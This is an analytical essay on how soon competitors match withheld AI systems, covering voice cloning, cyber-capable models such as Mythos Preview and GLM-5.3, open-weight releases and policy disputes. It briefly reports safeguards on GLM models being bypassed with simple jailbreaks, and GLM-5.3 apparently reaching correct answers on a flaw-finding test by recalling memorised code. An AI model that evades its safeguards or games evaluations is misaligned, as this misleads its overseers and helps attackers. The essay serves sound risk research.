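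Noisy recordings no longer seem to be much of an obstacle to voice cloning. In the Qwen team's tests for *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), the open model Dots.TTS-2B scored 76.69% for similarity to the original voice when the sample was noisy, and the team's own new system scored 76.14%. Both scored much higher than the commercial service ElevenLabs v3 in its noise-removing mode. Dots.TTS-2B had worse sound quality than the new system, but a caller using a cloned voice could blame that on a bad connection.

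### Safeguards and losses

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to do so. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but the testers thought it would be easy to get round. Thomas Claburn of The Register wrote that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account.

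The test shows how easily a new user could start, but not how often the companies catch abuse later, and six products are a small part of the market. One of the companies told Biometric Update that it already screened customers and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. Such a list might have stopped the Biden robocalls, but it doesn't protect private people, such as a pensioner's grandson, from having their voices cloned for a scam.

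The losses are much harder to measure. To support its call for regulation, Consumer Reports (2025) cited the nearly $3 billion that Americans lost to impostor scams in 2023. That total includes scams that didn't involve voice cloning. It also predates F5-TTS, so it can't show how better open models affected fraud. Victims may not know whether they heard a clone, and many never report the crime. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Rahul Sood of the security company Pindrop said that the pace of these scams and the believability of the voices had fundamentally changed. However, Sood gave no count of the scams, and Pindrop sells fraud detection.

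### Did the withholding achieve anything?

A sceptic can argue that withholding voice cloning achieved nothing once substitutes existed. A fraudster needs only one working tool, and by March 2024 several were on sale. Open-weight models have since removed the need to open an account. In the substitution formula, r would be close to 1 for anyone determined to clone a voice, and q would be high enough for a phone call.

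The sceptic is probably right about determined fraudsters after early 2024, but less clearly right about 2023. VALL-E was much more convincing than YourTTS, the public model Microsoft tested against it. If commercial services took several months to catch up, Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E may have prevented some fraud, though Microsoft also published its method, which helped others catch up.

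The other defence of withholding is that it kept voice cloning out of the best-known products while companies worked out how to check consent. ChatGPT had a vast audience in 2024, and some users would have tried cloning the voice of a colleague or former partner just because the feature was there. The substitution formula does not count these people because it starts from existing use, and a new feature in a popular product can create more. OpenAI's service now has the consent check the company called for in 2024, so the delay led to a safer product.

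But there is little sign that the rest of the industry used the time the same way. A year after OpenAI described its conditions for a broad release, four of the six products that Consumer Reports tested still relied on the customer's word. According to Claburn, the report's author accepted that open-source cloning complicates matters but still favoured pressuring companies. Such pressure makes sense if many abusers are casual and give up at the first obstacle.

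Whether they do can be tested, and the companies hold some of the evidence. OpenAI could count how many people fail its consent check, and a survey could ask how many of them then cloned the voice elsewhere. If most did, the check protects OpenAI's reputation more than it protects the public. Investigators could also use watermarks and the services' records to trace the tools behind a sample of confirmed scams. If most of the scams used open-weight models, that would support the sceptic. If most used easy consumer services, that would suggest that OpenAI's absence from that market had mattered. The best test would be for a large company to open cloning to everyone in some countries before others, so that researchers could see whether reports of cloned voices rose faster where the feature was available.

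## How soon others match a withheld frontier system

Microsoft withheld VALL-E in January 2023, and within 14 months the public could buy voice cloning from someone else. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an open-weight model came close to matching one of its main skills in under five months, even though a frontier model costs vastly more to build than a voice model.

A developer's lead time ends once the withheld ability is available elsewhere without restrictions, so a competitor that builds an equally good model but also restricts it does not end the lead time. The start depends on whose use of the time matters. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview in February, but most of its partners could only begin using it to repair their software in April. The end is harder to date because a new model can match an old one at some tasks and not at others,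 so each ability has its own lead time.

### What Mythos Preview could do

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts Anthropic's claim that the model, working by itself, had found and exploited zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't know about) in every major operating system and web browser. But the security expert Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says the disagreement is mainly about whether older models could do much the same.

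Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills, both of which an attacker needs. Discovery means finding a mistake in a program, such as a line of code that lets data spill into the wrong part of the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known mistake into an attack by working out what input will make the program crash or run the attacker's commands.

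Mythos Preview was clearly much better than its predecessors at exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against its date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the early scepticism came from people confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Several testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

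Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded more narrowly from its own tests that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly secured systems. The model completed the whole attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the network had no active defenders, and AISI left tests against them for later.

The evidence on discovery is more ambiguous. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in the public register was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic gave its partners free usage, which let them search on a very large scale, and an equally large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview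 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

### OpenAI's comparable model

GPT-5.5 also appeared in April. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later compared it with Mythos Preview, with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, and reported the scores in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws later used on Kimi K3, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 70.5% to 65.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

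OpenAI later offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios reported that OpenAI had made the model more permissive by 23 June, and that the model beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

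So Anthropic had a competitor with roughly comparable abilities within weeks. If OpenAI had sold those abilities to anyone who paid, the lead time would have ended by early summer, whatever Anthropic did. Any lead time after that depended on both companies holding back.

### How far behind the open-weight models were

Because both American companies were restricting access, an unrestricted equivalent was most likely to come from a developer that publishes its model weights. Several groups have tried to measure how far such developers lag behind the frontier.

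AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, paired each open-weight model with the closed model whose results were closest and compared their release dates. Its main test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that need some technical background to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

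AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released days after the American order on Fable 5. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but that model did not get as far.

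CAISI combined results from several benchmarks into a single ability scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. It then used the scale to find which earlier American model matched GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's researchers used the same kind of index they had built for Mythos Preview, and Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, applied it to Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure how long a task would take a human and how long a task each model could manage, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

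| Study | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Pooled benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking assessment | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of benchmarks | 6–7 months |
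| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | Length of task | 5.7 months |

AISI's own tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown open-weight models trailing by 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to be narrowing. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could manage had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model that trails by 5.7 months can manage tasks about half as long.

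### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from the choice of task. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on the simulated network, perhaps because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track during a long task. AISI couldn't tell which, and it is less confident in the network result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of general ability, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. That difference may be overstated, since people who run private tests often rent open-weight models from outside hosts, which can run them badly. Scores can also reflect memorized training data. The AI security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and tested whether GLM-5.3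 could find them. The model had seen much of the original code in training, and recalling it contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Memorization inflates closed models' scores too, so its effect on the gap is unclear.

Neither explanation accounts very well for the disagreement over GLM-5.3, which CAISI put about four months behind and Epoch AI six to seven. The April jump in what the best closed models could do probably matters more. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The best closed models were much weaker in January and February, six to seven months before the announcement. A model that falls just short of April's standard gets matched to February's models instead, so two studies can nearly agree about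 how good GLM-5.3 is and still differ by two months or more about how far behind it is.

AISI warned that its July result does not predict when open-weight models will match the April jump. GLM-5.2 took four months to match a model from February, before the jump. As a rough guide, if closed models had kept to Epoch AI's old trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. Open-weight models trailing that trend by four to seven months would have reached it between March and June 2027.

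But followers don't have to keep to a trend either. Once a leader has shown that a jump in some ability is possible, others can focus on that ability or get part of it by distillation. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Whether an open-weight model caught up

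In June 2026 Z.AI's chief executive told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would reach Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*). GLM-5.2 may already have matched Mythos at finding bugs, as SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed in a headline, but Mythos Preview's own advantage over older models at this task was doubtful. GLM-5.2 was well behind at developing exploits, scoring 21.4% on ExploitBench, which is well under half of Mythos Preview's score. Kimi K3 also scored far below Mythos Preview.

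GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. Z.AI announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. The company reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of attacking known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI suspects that the leading models were already close to the highest score CyberGym allows. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models.

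In Anthropic's own, more informative comparison, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived." Anthropic gains from the argument that open-weight models are dangerous, but it loses something by admitting that a cheap competitor is nearly as good as its own model. The comparison also fits CAISI's estimate of four months.

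Open-weight models still appear to trail Mythos Preview on long attacks. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3's average success rate across all 13 could therefore be at most 23%. Mythos Preview averaged 29.2% on Irregular's benchmark in the spring, although the scenarios may have changed since. Among closed models, Irregular saw the same kind of progress begin with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

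On this evidence, the lead in writing exploits lasted about 20 weeks, from 7 April to the end of August. The lead in carrying out a long attack unaided had probably not ended by late October. Z.AI's boast in June therefore turned out to be roughly right about one skill, and well ahead of schedule, but this doesn't prove that the company has matched the whole model.

GLM-5.3 was also available without effective restrictions, as the definition of lead time requires. It refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

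### What defenders did with 20 weeks

The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners had found by early June helped defenders only where repairs reached users in time. Call the time between finding a flaw and installing its repair on users' computers D, and call the lead time T. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate, they can close only those they find in the first T − D. The share they close before attackers arrive is

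(T − D) / T

With a lead time of 20 weeks, defenders who need 4 weeks to repair a flaw close 80% of the flaws they find. Those who need 12 weeks close 40%, and those who need 20 weeks or more close none in time. Cutting the repair time from 12 weeks to 6 would raise the share from 40% to 70%. If repairs still took 12 weeks, defenders would need a lead time of 40 weeks to reach 70%. A software company can often shorten its repair time, but no single developer controls how soon its rivals catch up.

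The share doesn't measure whether attackers would have found the same flaws. If a program has thousands of flaws and attackers look in different places, fixing a few hundred makes less difference than the total suggests. Under the formula, a lead time also does little to protect equipment whose owners rarely install fixes. A security executive quoted by SecureWorld worried most about networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, and for some of these no realistic lead time would be long enough.

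Mozilla shows how fast a well-organised partner can work. It began working with Anthropic in February and repaired 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. In Firefox 150 it repaired 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. Few other organisations with access are likely to have been as quick, because Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates straight to its users.

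Even Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before it delivers the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. In October Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could do this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. In April, Chmura (2026) had predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would exploit known, unpatched flaws more often.

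The lead time may therefore have helped in a way that the number of flaws doesn't measure. When Mozilla published its 271 repairs, hardly anyone outside the restricted programmes had a model that could quickly turn them into attacks. If a company had published as many repairs in September, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could have used them as hints for developing attacks.

### Attacks in the autumn

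Criminals were interested in open-weight models well before GLM-5.3. A security consultant told Axios that in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

The effect on actual attacks is disputed. In early October, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, with more attacks but no catastrophe. A run of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, and people began to speak of "Black October." On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his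 view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software.

Black October doesn't establish how soon others can match a withheld system, because it was mainly a wave of disclosures, and defenders may have found some of the disclosed flaws first. There was also a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but thieves were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help them. Investigators would have to identify the tools used in a good sample of the attacks to connect them with open-weight models.

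Lambert's argument also has a gap, because software had been through 20 weeks of repairs by the time GLM-5.3 arrived at the end of August. If September was quiet, the danger may have been exaggerated, or Anthropic's partners may have already fixed the vulnerabilities that were easiest to exploit. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by having GLM-5.3 attack the April and August versions of programs that partners had repaired and of programs that nobody had checked with Mythos Preview. If successful attacks fell much more for the partners' programs, that would suggest the delay had done some good.

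### The power of the selected partners

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, and the companies it chose could secure their own products before anyone else. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a "differential access program" for a few major technology companies. Z.AI used this as a selling point when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them, as Baptista and Chen reported. Z.AI has an obvious commercial motive, but a volunteer who maintains software that millions of people rely on has a reasonable complaint if a large company gets the better tool.

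Anthropic's supporters reply that general release would have given attackers the system on the same day as defenders. Defenders have to repair every flaw and then wait for users to install the repairs, while an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. In the formula, general release without safeguards sets T to zero, so defenders have no time to fix flaws before attackers can use the system.

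The strength of this reply depends on what the model added. Attackers need a working exploit, which programmers can often do without when they repair a flaw. If Mythos Preview was mainly an advance in exploit development, withholding it took more from attackers than from the defenders who were left out, since those defenders could still look for flaws with older models. They did lose a way to prove that a flaw is real, which would have reduced false alarms and greatly helped small teams with no time to check hundreds of reports.

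Z.AI's conduct weakens its case against restricted access. For two weeks it gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, which is the arrangement it was criticising, though for a much shorter time. Many software makers need more than two weeks to fix a single flaw, so defenders can't have gained much of a lead.

A larger group of partners would partly address the complaint about concentration, but it would also raise the risk that an attacker gets in through one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 0.1% chance of letting that happen during the lead time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is then about 5% with 50 partners and 63% with 1,000. The partners use the model on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, so Anthropic can end such a breach by shutting off the misused account once it notices.

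## Model weights and the cost of copying

If an attacker copied Mythos Preview's weights, Anthropic could not cut off their access by closing an account. The attacker could run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on for as long as they liked.

Copying cost is the cost of duplicating an existing system. For a drug or a rifle, it is roughly the cost of making another one. Model weights can be copied as a file. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two hours. The copy can run on two high-end desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

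While a developer keeps its weights private, anyone who wants an equivalent model has to pay the full cost of reproducing it or find someone who already has. Once the weights are available, they pay only the cost of copying them.

### What cheap copying changes

When a drug maker stops shipping a product, the existing stocks run out or expire. Model weights don't expire, and running a copy doesn't use it up, so a developer that regrets a release can only stop distributing new copies, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice.

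The developer also can't repair the old copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can patch their models for every user at once, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep the old version.

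A single release of model weights also supplies everyone. When Amazon stopped selling face recognition to the police, Clearview had to win over police forces one at a time. Whoever publishes weights doesn't have to increase production or even know who the users are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", which makes the copies hard to trace. The only remaining limit on what people do with the model is the computing power needed to run it.

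Theft can therefore do as much as a deliberate release, so a developer that withholds weights also needs good computer security. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service, planning to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Once a thief posts weights online, anyone can download and copy them, whereas a stolen crate of sedatives could supply only a few prisons. A government that stole a model's weights and kept them secret would add only one user, though the developer couldn't stop it from sharing them later.

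### The unilateralist's curse

When one release supplies everyone, the least cautious developer decides for all of them. If each of N developers independently releases with probability p, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. To get that below 10%, all ten would have to cut their own chance to about 1%.

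A harmful action can be taken even if no party is greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several parties who can each take some action and who all want only the common good. The action's true value is negative if it does more harm than good. Each party estimates that value with a random error and acts if its estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome even if the average is accurate. If the true value is one standard deviation of the errors (roughly their typical size) below zero, each party has a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four parties and 82% with ten.

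A party that knows about the curse can correct for it by asking what it would believe if everyone else had considered the action and declined. In one version of the model, the true values vary as much as the errors do. A party deciding alone should then act on any positive estimate, but one of two parties should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1. Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest deferring to a majority vote or to an existing institution. If the action is beneficial, a few overly cautious parties do no harm, because only one party has to go ahead.

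One objection to the unilateralist's curse is that people who acted alone have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of those with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. Whether a similar counterweight exists for model weights depends on the developer. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its weights closed, while a less-known company may gain customers by publishing its own.

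The 65% also depends on the developers deciding independently, but they read one another's papers and see many of the same test results. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an alarming demonstration that cuts every developer's chance of releasing to 1%, and that without one each developer's chance is 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of the ten developers will release falls from 65% to 49%. Competition can raise that chance, because a developer that expects someone else to publish soon has less reason to wait. Both effects appeared in 2019, in the first real test of withholding a language model's weights.

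### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in a wide range of styles. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Many machine-learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt, while people working on AI policy mostly approved.

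The company then released GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the gaps between stages allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models got larger.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would release his replica in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model. OpenAI's example and its willingness to talk seem to have made the others more cautious.

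Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published a full-sized replica, using about $50,000 worth of computing power that Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that many people could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. They too were responding to what other developers could do, but they concluded that they might as well publish. If enough people assume that someone is bound to release a model, that assumption will lead one of them to release it.

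OpenAI released its own full GPT-2 model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the August version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat and that motivated people could replicate such models anyway. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give developers a complete example of staged release.

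The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the withholding worked. For more than two months before the full release, anyone could download the students' replica, and OpenAI still saw little sign of abuse. GPT-2 probably wasn't very useful to criminals. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as a way to set a precedent for models that might matter more. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

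Since then, reproducing GPT-2 has become very cheap. A programmer quoted by Willison (2026) estimates that the model originally cost about $43,000 to train, and by January 2026 could train a slightly better one for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. But frontier models have become far more expensive to train, so two students with a grant of cloud computing could no longer replicate one. Publishing a frontier model's weights therefore gives away much more than it did in 2019, because copying them is still almost free.

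The other developers have changed as well. OpenAI could talk Leahy out of a release because he was one researcher with little to gain from it. Z.AI and Moonshot AI publish weights as part of their business, so a conversation about responsible publication is less likely to stop them.

### Who publishes weights in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, though OpenAI has published the weights of weaker ones. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source (quoted by Willison). That July, a week before the planned launch of OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, he postponed it to allow more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote (Gizmodo, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark made the same point about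 retiring an old model: "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The model, gpt-oss, came out in two sizes on 5 August, about three weeks late. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, observed that OpenAI still kept its most valuable technology private.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, since an attacker with the weights could do the same. They trained it further on biological threats and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than models that were already open.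 These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with existing open models applies the logic of the substitution rate, since a release does little extra harm if people can already download something just as good. That is reasonable for one release but a poor rule for a whole industry. If every developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the best open one, each release raises the limit for the next, and many small increases can lead to a dangerous model without any one of them looking decisive.

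Meta used to be the best-known American publisher of weights, with its Llama models, but it now keeps its strongest model closed. In October 2026 it launched the closed Muse Wonder a few days before it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

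Meta's October release of Muse Spark Open was at most a partial return to openness, although Chen (2026) treated it as a return in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September the company wouldn't say whether it would open 1.3.

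Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which Z.AI and Moonshot released over the summer. He writes that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one.

The leading developers keep their weights closed partly to recover their costs. American companies will spend about $700 billion on data centres, chips and computing power in 2026, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026). If a leading developer published its weights, any cloud company could offer the model, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it. A developer that is behind gives up less by publishing, because customers won't pay much for a second-best closed model. They may build products on a model they can download, and the developer can then charge the biggest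 users. Meta's licence requires a separate agreement from any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue that builds the model into its products. Lambert says other developers use similar terms to get a share of what hosting companies earn.

### The dispute over openness

A business that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its customers' data to the developer, and the developer can't take the model away. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, while anyone with a downloaded model could carry on as before. Researchers can also examine and alter the weights of a downloaded model, and repeat an experiment on a model that hasn't changed.

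Open weights also lower prices, because many companies can host the same model. In 2026, more than 200 AI and technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the letter in effect defended Chinese models without mentioning China.

Critics worry most about attackers, who can run an open model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and sensitive biology tasks and found that it refused none of them. The model's defenders point out that Hugging Face used it to help fend off OpenAI's AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because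 hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

Actual attacks provide some evidence for both sides. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That shows criminals use open-weight models, but not that they needed one for this attack. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have been planning attacks mostly with closed AI, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but wanted tests for all powerful models.

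The two sides are partly talking about different models. Privacy, lower prices and independence from a supplier are worth having even if a model is useless for hacking. Papadatos objects to publishing dangerous capabilities, which most open models lack. The hard cases are models like GLM-5.2, whose skill at security work helped Hugging Face and would also help an attacker.

### American companies and Chinese models

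On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

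In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen had already acknowledged that companies do this for competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). The practice is common. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures cited in Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, so Qwen's success may owe a lot to the shortage of good Western alternatives.

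American developers kept their best weights private, so companies that wanted downloadable weights substituted Chinese ones. *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed models at home and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

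The chairmen also object that Chinese developers are making powerful hacking abilities freely available, which fits awkwardly with their call for more open weights. They could resolve this by asking for American models that are good at ordinary work and poor at hacking. That might suit Airbnb's customer support, but it would be harder for Cursor, because both its customers and attackers want a model that understands code very well.

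Their main comparison is with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is imperfect when it comes to dependence on a supplier, because a release can't be undone, which protects the user as well. If Alibaba stopped publishing, Airbnb could keep using the copies of Qwen it already has and would depend on Alibaba only for the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee, however, points to newer licences that make some large users negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, American developers' restraint would become more effective, since the people they refuse would have fewer new models to turn to.

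### Keeping the choice open

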